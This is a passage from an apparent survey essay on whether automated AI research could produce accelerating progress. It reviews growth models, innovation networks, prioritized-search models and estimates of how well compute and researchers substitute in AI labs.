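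### Why more capable AI may not be enough

In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI research, because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. This is the reason for the earlier separation of capability (the share of tasks AI can do) from efficiency (its output per unit of inference compute). Tadepalli then lets AI progress improve both and asks whether the feedback loop can sustain itself with a fixed number of chips and staff.

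Say that a 1% rise in the level of AI technology raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. Progress accelerates only if both

λη > 1−φ and λμ/(1−σ) > 1−φ.

Suppose λ = 1, φ = 0 and σ = 0.5. A tenfold advance in technology then requires ten times the research effort to keep the growth rate steady. If AI can already do nearly every task but η = 0.8, the advance gives the laboratory only 6.3 times as much AI labour, so the growth rate falls by 37%. Extending AI to more tasks does not help, because the same chips have to do all of them.

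If the number of chips is fixed, only efficiency gains can add AI workers. Tadepalli therefore compares these gains to population growth in Jones's model, where progress also slows if the number of human researchers stays constant. Efficiency gains alone don't prevent a slowdown either. If AI labour is practically unlimited but μ is 0.4, the tenfold advance shrinks the human share of tasks by a factor of 2.5. This raises the ceiling on research effort only 6.3-fold, so growth again falls by 37%.

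The claim that capability alone stalls is narrower than it sounds, because Tadepalli counts improvement on tasks AI can already do as a gain in efficiency. A new model that writes much better code at the same cost would count as more efficient, though most people would call it more capable.

Tadepalli estimates both conditions as ratios that must exceed 1. The ratio for efficiency is 1.07 (95% range 0.45 to 2.52), so each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. The ratio for capability is 3.45 (95% range 0.60 to 8.22). Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, because the figure depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence. Efficiency has the lower ratio in 80% of simulations, and knowing its rate of progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

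The capability estimate starts from the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. This is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. Tadepalli combines the horizon's growth with the spread of task lengths in METR's set of 96 tasks, and concludes that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work still left to people. With horizons doubling every 131 days, AI would automate 92% of the remaining work each year, or 69% if only software progress is counted. Jones and Tonetti's estimate for American business was 1.7% a year.

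AI research may well be much easier to automate than the average business, but a fortyfold difference is suspiciously large. METR can include only tasks that it can time and score, and much of what a research director does can't be timed or scored. Still, the capability ratio would have to fall by more than two-thirds to become the lower of the two.

The efficiency ratio has less room for error. Tadepalli measures research effort by growth in laboratory staff, which is about 2.4-fold a year. If total effort tripled each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the ratio would drop from 1.07 to 0.84 and the loop would fail. Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, is more optimistic in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that software gains outpace the growth in effort they require. The central estimate is so close to the threshold that confidence in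 either direction seems premature.

### Loops that run through several technologies

Better software can lead to better chips, which make still better software possible. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models these connections as an innovation network, in which advances in one research sector raise the productivity of others.

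Each pair of sectors has its own elasticity. Suppose a 1% advance in software raises the flow of software improvements by 0.8% and of chip improvements by 0.4%, while a 1% advance in chips raises the flow of software improvements by 0.3% and of chip improvements by 0.7%. Neither field could sustain acceleration alone, since 0.8 and 0.7 are both below 1. But if both technologies advance by 1%, the flow of improvements rises by 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1% in software and by 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1% in chips, so growth in both accelerates.

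The dominant eigenvalue of the table of elasticities is 1.1. Sectors generally advance at different rates, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which the network multiplies a mix of advances whose proportions it preserves. Acceleration requires the eigenvalue to exceed 1, just as it required the total to exceed 1 for a single technology. A bottleneck in one field therefore slows overall progress less if progress in other fields can relieve it.

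Davidson and colleagues simulate such a network using numbers based on recent trends in AI progress. If AI fully automates software research and just 5% of the tasks in other sectors, their model reaches a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if automation advances fast enough.

Under Tadepalli's capability condition, in a field where 1−φ is 3 and σ is 0.5, the share of tasks left to people must shrink by more than a factor of 2.8 with every doubling of knowledge. At σ = 0.3, the factor is 4.3. In a field like chips, where 1−φ is 0.2, the share needs to shrink by only about 7% per doubling at σ = 0.5. As the doublings come faster, automation has to speed up too. This is the main difference from the model of Aghion and colleagues, in which automation is steady.

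The six-year figure deserves caution, both because of Ord's point about generation times and because the simulation assumes full automation of software research, which is a very strong assumption. The more general finding, that loops too weak to sustain themselves separately can do so together, depends much less on particular numbers.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the odds that a loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The essay gives its reasoning without the mathematics, and the odds are personal judgements. The loops with the best odds are also the slowest, because a laboratory can adopt a better algorithm within days but a chip factory takes years to build.

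### Paying for the scarce input

Investment can relieve a shortage as well. If experimental compute holds back research, an extra chip becomes more valuable, and companies have a reason to buy more. Better AI can raise the money, either through one company's revenue or through the output of the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues add this economic loop to their condition:

pq/(1−φ) + yt + pye/(1−φ) > 1.

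Here y is the percentage by which output rises when AI capability rises by 1%, t is the elasticity of capability to training compute and data together, and e is the elasticity of algorithmic improvements to experimental and inference compute together. The formula assumes that a 1% rise in output raises investment in each of these inputs by 1%.

The failing example from the start had p = 2, q = 0.3 and φ = 0.2, which makes the first term 0.75. If t = 2, e = 0.5 and y = 0.1, the economic loops add 0.2 and 0.125, bringing the total to 1.075, which meets the condition. With the other values unchanged, y only has to exceed about 0.08, so even a modest effect on output can be enough when the algorithmic loop falls short on its own. But the condition doesn't show how long this takes, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loops to be slower.

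So far, AI has had little visible effect on output. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, find that investment in data centres has climbed sharply while AI's effects on productivity appear small. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that building data centres alone has raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, largely because the country imports most of the equipment. Furman's figure measures the effect of spending on AI rather than using it, so it is not an estimate of y.

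AI companies can keep buying chips anyway because investors fund them in advance of expected revenue, so y for a single company depends partly on what investors believe. More spending also does not buy proportionally more chips. Carollo and colleagues report rising prices for memory chips and other data centre inputs, and Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.

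The revenue to pay for chips will probably have to come from AI with broad capabilities. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that research contributes less to economic growth than people assume, and that the companies that do it capture little of its value. If so, AI that excels only at research would have trouble earning enough to cover the cost of its chips.

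### From capability to economic growth

Epoch AI's GATE model simulates a whole economy in which investment in chips and software automates more tasks, which raises output and pays for further investment. According to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth above 30% a year requires AI to automate roughly 50–70% of tasks. Even bottlenecks considerably stronger than those implied by the default σ of about 0.61 usually don't prevent a large acceleration.

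This is more compatible with the weak-link models than it seems. At that σ, if machines do half of the tasks, output is capped at about 6 times what people could produce alone, and if they do 70%, at about 21 times. Output could therefore grow by 30% a year for roughly seven to twelve years without further automation. Epoch AI considers the acceleration in the first simulated years far too fast to be plausible.

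Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) models long-run growth in an economy where AI becomes able to do all work. The economy eventually automates everything essential for growth, though people may keep some inessential jobs, and output then grows in proportion to compute. The economy would eventually grow by 41% a year if compute doubled every two years, but by only 4% a year if compute grew at that rate. The bottleneck would have moved entirely from people to chips and whatever it takes to make and power them.

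*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, covers only the period to 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by then and GDP grows by 15% a year. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. Most of the difference comes from assumptions about the pace of AI, which is the point in dispute.

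In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI capabilities are exploding but doubt that GDP will follow soon. They consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely over the next 10 to 15 years and call 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline, though they stress that this is not a forecast. They suggest thinking first about how rich the population will be. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year, which would already be a huge change from the current 2%. An economy growing at 16.6% a year would be ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30.

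They agree that growth theory permits an explosion, since even a textbook model produces one when machines replace labour quickly enough. In their view, though, several things would all have to go right:

- Automation would have to spread quickly through the whole economy, including jobs too messy for AI to take over easily.
- People would have to keep spending heavily on the things that AI makes cheap. If they spend the savings on scarce land, or on services they want from another person, growth depends on those instead.
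- Somebody would have to buy the extra output, and firms would have to invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks would have to leave the gains intact.
- Automated research would have to make technology itself grow explosively.

Only the last of these is about research. The others concern the step from capability to output, so Moll and Imas could be right about GDP even if AI research accelerates sharply, which would be the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe. That outcome would also weaken the economic loop, though a few AI companies could still grow very fast in an economy growing by 5%.

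Growth just above 10% probably doesn't require everything to go right at once. In Epoch AI's simulations, growth gets well past that level while humans still do a third or more of tasks, and in the network of Davidson and colleagues, very little automation outside software is enough. But neither result answers the objections about demand and slow adoption, including the time firms need to reorganise, which seem the strongest for the next ten years.

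In the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. Moll's side loses if American GDP per person grows by at least 15% in any single year by the end of 2033. At those odds, MacAskill's side of the bet is attractive to anyone who puts the chance of such a year above 20%, so its members need not think explosive growth is likely.

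## Models of proposing ideas and testing them

Growth models use σ to describe how well thinking can replace experiments, but its value is either assumed or inferred from rough data. Other models start from what researchers do, which is to propose ideas that might work and then test them.

### More combinations than anyone can test

Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) treats new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties to get new ones. For example, Edison tried thousands of materials as the filament of a light bulb before one worked, and the finished bulb could then become part of desk lamps and headlights. Because every success can be used in further combinations, the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas.

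In an example from the essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an economy starts with 100 ideas, which form 4,950 pairs. If 1% of the pairs work, testing them all yields 49 new ideas, and the 149 ideas then form 6,076 untried pairs. The number of untried pairs reaches 1.6 million by the sixth round and 153 million by the seventh. At $1 million per test, the entire American economy of 2020 could pay for 21 million tests a year, so the supply of ideas limits progress through the sixth round and the budget limits it after that.

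In Weitzman's model, spending more on a combination also improves its chances. Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, write the yearly number of useful new ideas as

H π(sY/H).

H is the number of new combinations, Y is the economy's output and s is the share of output that goes to research. The function π gives the probability that a combination becomes useful knowledge, which depends on how much researchers spend on it, so the number of useful ideas is Hπ(sY/H). As H grows, spending per combination shrinks towards zero and the number of useful ideas approaches π′(0)sY, which does not contain H. Here π′(0) is the number of useful ideas per dollar when combinations are plentiful.

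For example, suppose the research budget is $100 million and each combination's probability of success is x/(1+x), where x is the amount spent on it in millions of dollars. Testing ten combinations then yields about 9 useful ideas, testing 100 yields 50, and testing 1,000 yields about 91. The yield can't exceed 100 with this budget, however many combinations are tested. Doubling the budget raises the yield by about 5% with ten combinations and by about 83% with 1,000.

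In the long run, knowledge and output grow at the same constant rate, because each year's ideas raise output and a fixed share of output pays for more research. Tsur and Zemel show that an economy that chooses its research budget would also end up spending a constant share, if it is patient enough and doesn't start out too poor.

The weaker part of the theory is the constant growth rate, which requires the cost of a useful idea to stay the same once combinations are plentiful. Bloom and colleagues found that progress has instead become much more expensive. Growth in the model can stop if combinations keep getting harder to develop, or become infinite if they keep getting easier. The argument that a growing supply of ideas eventually exceeds the capacity to test them requires much weaker assumptions.

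In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2022) finds it disappointing that combinations play almost no role in the growth rate in Weitzman's model. In Jones's alternative, combinations differ in quality and people use only the best one found so far. After researchers have evaluated K combinations, the chance that the next one is better than all of them is about 1/K, so improvements soon become rare. Productivity can still grow exponentially if researchers evaluate every combination of a list of ingredients and the list grows exponentially. But this requires many more evaluations as the list grows, since lengthening it from 100 ingredients to 104 multiplies the number of combinations by 16.

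Nobody could increase physical tests at that pace. As the psychohistory essay points out, Jones's result therefore requires people to sort through combinations with almost no effort and do proper research only on the promising ones. AI could plausibly help with the sorting, but it would have to rule out most combinations without considering them one by one, because just 266 ingredients have about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe.

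### Choosing what to test

If only 1% of candidates work, the same laboratory, running 100 tests a year, makes one discovery a year on average. This doesn't change if AI proposes ten times as many candidates of the same quality. If AI ranks the candidates well enough that 5% of those tested work, the laboratory averages five discoveries a year, as many as five such laboratories would make without AI.

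The extra candidates become useful once there is a good ranking. Among 100 candidates with a 1% success rate, only one works, so no ranking could find five. Among 1,000, about ten work, and a perfect ranking would find them all. The laboratory would need about 10,000 candidates to fill its 100 tests with successes.

Better thinking can replace more experiments when experiments often fail. Choosing experiments better could increase discoveries up to a hundredfold in a laboratory with a 1% success rate, but could only double them in one with a 50% success rate. While most experiments fail, raising the success rate multiplies discoveries just as running more experiments does, which resembles the Cobb-Douglas case, where the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 1. Once nearly all experiments succeed, more thinking adds almost nothing, as when σ = 0. An estimate of σ from a period when most experiments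 failed could therefore be too high for a later period when AI chooses them well.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, call this process prioritized search. A predictive model, which can be a human expert's intuition or an AI system, gives each candidate a probability of success. The innovator tests candidates from the most to the least promising and stops at the first success or when the next candidate's chance is too low to justify the cost of testing it.

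Better prediction can raise or lower the number of tests worth running. Suppose that each of 1,000 candidate molecules seems to have a 0.8% chance of working. A better model then picks out 100 with a 6% chance and leaves the other 900 with about 0.2%. If a test costs 1% of what a success is worth, no candidate was worth testing before, and now 100 are. If a test costs 0.5%, the innovator would previously have tested all 1,000 if necessary, but now gives up after 100 failures. The innovator is still better off, because the average search takes 17 tests instead of 125, while the chance of finding a molecule that works falls only from 99.97% to 99.8%.

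Agrawal and colleagues mostly assume that innovators can buy as many tests as they like at a fixed price, but many laboratories can't. Suppose each test costs 1% of the value of a success, but a laboratory can run only 20 of the 100 tests now worth running. Its chance of success is then 71%, and if all 20 fail, one more test would be worth six times its cost. Better prediction has replaced some tests and made the remaining ones more valuable. Agrawal and colleagues therefore describe prediction and testing as complements and warn that the gains from AI may not arrive without large investments in testing capacity.

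The shortage may also appear at a later stage. In *Superhuman Science* (2022), Agrawal and colleagues model innovation as a series of stages and find that better prediction can increase or decrease the demand for later tests, depending on the type of innovation. For instance, if a laboratory's successes rise from one a year to five, but each needs a field trial and there is room for only two trials a year, the number of finished products at most doubles.

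### Fast tests and slow tests

How a laboratory schedules its tests also affects how many problems it can solve. Suppose it has several problems, with 20 candidate solutions for each, and every candidate has a 5% chance of success. Testing all 20 at once gives it a 64% chance of solving a problem. Testing them one at a time and stopping at the first success gives the same chance but takes only 13 tests on average. With 100 tests a year, the laboratory can therefore work through almost eight problems instead of five and solve five on average instead of 3.2, without better ideas or more equipment.

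Running tests in sequence takes longer than running them in parallel. If each test takes a year, parallel tests give an answer after one year, but sequential tests take 13 years on average. If each test takes a day, the sequence takes only about two weeks. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that laboratories tend to run either slow tests in parallel or fast tests in sequence. A drug company facing years of clinical trials largely has to run them in parallel.

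Testing in sequence also lets the predictive model learn from each result before choosing the next test. In "self-driving" laboratories, AI proposes an experiment, a robot carries it out, and the result improves the next proposal. Agrawal and colleagues think better prediction could push more research towards this arrangement, but the necessary investment and reorganisation may take a long time. Factories likewise had to change their layout before they gained much from electricity.

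### When prediction cannot replace tests

A ranking of candidates can only be as good as the data behind it. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, names three conditions that make a scientific problem suitable for AI: too many combinations to try all of them, a clear objective, and enough data or a way to simulate it. Agrawal and colleagues add that existing prediction methods should be poor, because otherwise AI has little to improve. In *AI in Science* (2026), they also expect the returns to AI to differ between biology, where data is plentiful, and physics, where anomalies are sparse.

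Data about failures are especially hard to get. Journals prefer to publish successes, and failed experiments often stay in notebooks, so a model trained on published results has few examples of what to rule out. A laboratory can produce the missing data by testing candidates it is unsure about, but this uses up tests, so a shortage of them can also hold back better predictions. If the laboratory uses 20 of its 100 tests this way and none of them succeeds, it makes four discoveries this year instead of five. Over two years, it comes out ahead only if the new data raise next year's success rate from 5% to more than 6%.

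Some outcomes depend on chance or on things nobody has measured. If even the best candidates have only a 10% chance of success given all the information a model could use, 100 tests yield about ten discoveries, however good the ranking is. The number of discoveries can approach 100 only where outcomes are almost perfectly predictable.

The law can also require a test whose result everyone already expects. Regulators generally require human trials before a company may sell a new drug. Suppose one in ten drugs entering trials succeeds. Perfect prediction would let companies skip trials of the nine that would fail, but the tenth would still need its full trial. Companies could develop many more drugs with the same trial capacity, though a patient waiting for a particular drug might not get it any sooner.

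### Combining distant fields

Prediction may also affect which discoveries people attempt. If AI works best where data are plentiful, researchers may crowd into topics that are already well explored, which economists call the streetlight effect. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, cite a study by Hao and co-authors of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but the range of topics narrowed by 4.6%. (More productive scientists may also be more likely to adopt AI, so the threefold difference is not necessarily its effect.)

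Bazzichi and colleagues' own model gives a different reason why AI could make research less ambitious. Firms choose how distant the ideas they combine are from each other. Distant combinations succeed less often but add more knowledge when they do. A successful firm earns monopoly profits until another innovation displaces it. AI makes every combination easier, especially distant ones, but it also helps rivals and draws more firms into research, so each monopoly ends sooner. This effect is stronger for distant discoveries because they open up more opportunities for other firms.

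As AI takes over more research tasks, firms at first attempt more distant combinations. In the baseline simulation, they start moving back towards nearer ones once AI does about 80% of the tasks, but knowledge growth keeps rising because discoveries become more frequent. With other parameters, firms start moving back at about 25%, and knowledge growth starts to fall at about 70%. Research could then slow down even as AI, compute and ideas all became more abundant, because firms would have less reason to attempt the most valuable projects.

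The parameters are illustrative, so these percentages are not forecasts. The reversal also depends on the assumption that distant discoveries help rivals more than near ones do. Without that assumption, more automation never makes firms less ambitious. Models by Joshua Gans, which Bazzichi and colleagues review, show the opposite pattern, in which moderately capable AI encourages incremental research and only highly capable AI encourages novel work. Economic theory does not yet settle whether AI will push research toward incremental or novel work.

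Bazzichi and colleagues also put no fixed limit on the number of attempts, since any firm can enter research by paying the cost. Their baseline numbers can still be used to estimate what a laboratory with limited tests might do. Doubling the distance of a combination from 1 to 2 makes a success add about 1.5 times as much knowledge. Without AI, the doubling also cuts the success rate by 63%, so the laboratory would get 44% less knowledge per attempt. When AI does 80% of the tasks, the success rate falls by only 32%, and the more distant combination yields very slightly more knowledge per attempt. A laboratory that cared about knowledge rather than monopoly profits would then have reason to use some of its tests on more distant ideas.

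## Statistical estimates of what limits AI research: compute, researchers and data

All of these models depend on how well thinking can replace experiments, and economists probably have the best chance of measuring this in AI research. Its experiments run on similar chips, so they share a unit (the number of calculations) and a market price (the rent for a chip). Economists have no comparable way to add up a biology department's mouse studies and microscopes. Computing has also become far cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and economists infer σ from how companies respond to such changes. But AI companies publish little about their research, so most of the available figures come from leaked documents, share prospectuses and estimates based on them.

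### What AI companies spend on research

Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI used its computing power in 2024. Press reports put the company's spending at $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference compute and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI spread the cost of research compute over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion. Adding training compute brings the total for research and development to $5 billion.

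Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs that produced the models OpenAI released. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges comes to about $400 million. All the final runs together cost around $500 million, or a tenth of the research and development total. These numbers are rough because they are based on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over.

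Two much smaller Chinese companies show the same pattern as OpenAI. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found from the companies' prospectuses that final runs took 22.6% of the research compute budget at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax's share fits the expectation that companies behind the frontier explore less because they can copy what works, but Z.ai's does not. Some of the remaining money paid for generating training data rather than for experiments, which matters for whether data is running out.

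All the inputs are growing very fast. The staff figure in the table comes from estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, and the spending figures come from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

| Input | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at leading AI companies, 2023–2025 | 2 to 3 times | Cunningham and colleagues |
| New AI chip capacity worldwide, since 2024 | 2.5 times (about 6 times in 2023) | Epoch AI |
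| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3 times | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4 times | Epoch AI |
| Compute in the largest training runs, since 2020 | 5 times | Epoch AI |

The last row raises a problem because, if the largest training runs grow fivefold a year and chip capacity only 2.5-fold, the world's chips can carry out fewer frontier-sized runs each year. The leading companies can sustain fivefold growth for a while by taking a larger share of all chips. After that, as Epoch AI points out, construction of new capacity would have to speed up, although capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

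Companies are behaving as if compute were scarce. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for chips and data centres at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), about half of the quarter's bill was for chips rented at short notice, which cost significantly more than chips under multi-year contracts. The company has also committed to about $895 billion of future purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. The premium it pays for short-notice chips shows that compute is scarce, but Anthropic also needs chips to serve its customers, so the premium doesn't show that a shortage of experiments limits its research.

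### Estimating σ from wages and compute prices

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate σ for AI research. They assume that a company picks the cheapest mix of researchers and compute for whatever amount of research effort it wants. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, the company uses more of it per researcher, and the size of the change reveals σ:

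ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages and companies respond by using ten times as much compute per staff member, σ is 1. If they use a hundred times as much, σ is 2. If they don't change the amount of compute per staff member, σ is 0.

Whitfill and Wu's data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each of one company in one year. Staff numbers come from a business database that doesn't separate researchers from salespeople. Wages come from company accounts for DeepMind and OpenAI's early years, and from job advertisements and salary websites for the rest. The price of compute is the rent for the chips each company probably used, adjusted for their speed. No company reports its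 research compute over time, so Whitfill and Wu take a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and apply that ratio to every company and year.

The estimated elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute is σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On this estimate, the two are good substitutes, and limited compute would not cap the progress of a laboratory with unlimited AI researchers.

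They then define the scarce input differently. Results from small models may be a poor guide to what works in very large ones, in which case useful experiments have to grow along with the frontier. The scarce input is then the number of frontier-sized experiments a laboratory can run, rather than raw compute. This number is research compute divided by the compute in a full training run. With this definition, the estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

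A made-up example shows how the same history can give an estimate of σ above or below 1. Suppose that compute becomes 10 times cheaper relative to wages, companies use 100 times as much of it per researcher, and the largest training run grows 1,000-fold. Measured in raw compute, these changes give σ = 2. But a frontier-sized experiment now needs 1,000 times the compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs 100 times as much relative to a researcher's wages, and companies run a tenth as many per researcher. Measured in frontier-sized experiments, σ is therefore 0.5. Spending on compute rises tenfold relative to wages under both measures, so compute's growing share of spending can't show which estimate is right unless the two sides first agree on whether experiments became cheaper or more expensive.

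Whitfill and Wu repeat both estimates in several ways.

| Version | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 and later | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different measure of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to isolate the effect of prices | 2.77 | 0.13 |

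The paper describes its results as qualitatively similar, but that description fits the first column slightly less well. At σ = 0.89 the inputs are complements, and with equal weights research effort has a ceiling of roughly 300 times its present level. Although that ceiling is very high, the estimate means that the case for the inputs being substitutes depends on how one measures the price of a chip.

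The second column is less reliable than it looks. Research compute in the data is always a third of training compute, so when the regression holds training compute constant, it also holds research compute constant, and only staff numbers can vary. The estimate depends on whether companies with equally large training runs had fewer employees when wages were high relative to compute prices. It contains no independent information about how many experiments those companies ran. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio of research compute to training compute changed over time.

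The ratio did change soon after their data end. OpenAI used less compute for the final training of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, while its projected research compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. (Whether the constant ratio should have been a third, or nine as Epoch AI's split for 2024 implies, makes no difference to the estimates. Only changes in it do.)

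In the first column, by contrast, the estimate of σ is probably too high, because the regression attributes all the growth in compute purchases to falling prices. Companies also bought more compute because they had discovered that larger models worked better, and they would have done so even at constant prices.

A value near zero is also hard to reconcile with the companies' hiring. If extra researchers were useless without extra frontier-sized experiments, and the number of those experiments was flat, then AI companies gained almost nothing by doubling or tripling their staff every year. Some of the new employees worked on products, but surely not all of them. The true σ is therefore probably between the two estimates, but it could be above or below 1.

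Even a perfect estimate from 2014 to 2024 might not apply to automated research, because compute became abundant relative to researchers during that period. Automation would make researchers abundant relative to compute, and nobody has yet observed a company in that position for long.

### A number from manufacturing

Before anyone had estimated σ for AI research, Epoch AI used a value of about 0.7, which the economists Oberfield and Raval had estimated for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch AI argued that if the inputs to AI research were complements of that strength, an acceleration driven by software alone would fade before efficiency had risen tenfold.

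Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, replies to this argument. With equal weights on compute and labour and a fixed amount of compute, the borrowed elasticity of substitution caps AI research at about six times today's speed. Economists' estimates of this elasticity for other industries run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which correspond to caps from about 2 to 100 times today's speed.

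Davidson considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 rather unlikely, which puts σ between about 0.83 and 1. Davidson argues that unlimited AI researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the code. Manufacturing offers few such opportunities, since a washing machine manufacturer can't learn much by making tiny washing machines.

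The table shows how fast research would go in each case, as a multiple of today's speed, with compute fixed.

| σ | 100 times the thinking | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 7.7 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 10 | 32 | 316 | none |

Forethought concludes that within the preferred range of σ, compute would not matter much until thinking had grown about 100,000-fold. Judging by the table, it would matter somewhat sooner, because when thinking has grown a thousandfold, research is already three times slower with σ = 0.83 than with σ = 1.

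The equal weights also make the estimates more optimistic. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If compute accounts for the other two-thirds, the ceiling falls from 5.7 to 2.8 at σ = 0.71, and from 32 to under 8 at σ = 0.83. Research could still become 30 times as fast before reaching a hard limit, but σ would have to be about 0.89.

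This part of the dispute depends on intuitions about how much an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could do with today's chips. Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic can accept that the answer is "not that much".

Davidson's other arguments are mostly about why manufacturing is a poor guide. Estimates of σ tend to be higher over longer periods, and a Cobb-Douglas function (σ = 1) describes long-run growth fairly well. Charles Jones has suggested this is because firms need time to invent production methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Human firms take years or decades, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. That seems optimistic if they also have to test the new methods, because the tests would use the same scarce compute.

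The estimates also come from a narrow range of data. In a typical study, the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas forecasts about automated research extend the same curve over several factors of ten. Economists chose the CES form mainly because it is convenient, and nobody has tested it over that range. This is a good reason to distrust any constant elasticity, 0.9 as much as 0.7.

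The studies also measure the effect of more researchers rather than better ones. When eight AI researchers were asked how fast progress would be if everyone in their field were as good as its top people, their median guess was six times as fast. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but it would be surprising if quality made no difference, because better researchers get more out of each experiment. Adding more mediocre researchers to a team mainly lengthens the wait for chips.

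Finally, there may be several routes to better AI, some of which need little compute. If AI researchers can choose among them, the relevant σ is the one for the most favourable route. After weighing these arguments, even Davidson, who is on the more optimistic side of the dispute, gives only a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone could at some point multiply effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year. Effective training compute counts a gain in algorithmic efficiency as though it were extra chips.

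### When better algorithms stretch the compute

Davidson's most important objection is that better algorithms increase effective compute even if the number of chips stays fixed. If researchers make algorithms twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability.

Neither side's value of σ captures this, because σ describes how inputs combine at one moment. A Jones-style equation can include it by letting the stock of knowledge A multiply both inputs:

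dA/dt = θ A^φ (A^a K)^κ (A^b L)^λ

Here K is the number of chips available for experiments and L is the number of researchers, human or AI. The exponent a measures how much new ideas increase what each chip can do, and b measures how much they improve the researchers. The exponents κ (kappa) and λ measure how much extra compute and extra labour speed up research. With K and L fixed, progress accelerates if φ + aκ + bλ exceeds 1.

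Suppose φ = 0.2 and κ = λ = 0.5. If ideas fully augment both inputs (a = b = 1), the sum is 1.2 and progress accelerates. If they augment only the researchers (a = 0), the sum is 0.7 and progress slows.

This version multiplies the inputs together, as in the Cobb-Douglas case. If a CES function with σ below 1 replaces the product, research effort eventually follows whichever input grows more slowly. With a = b = 1, neither input lags, so the sum is still 1.2 for any σ. With a = 0, it drops to 0.2. How complementary compute and thinking are therefore matters only if ideas augment one less than the other.

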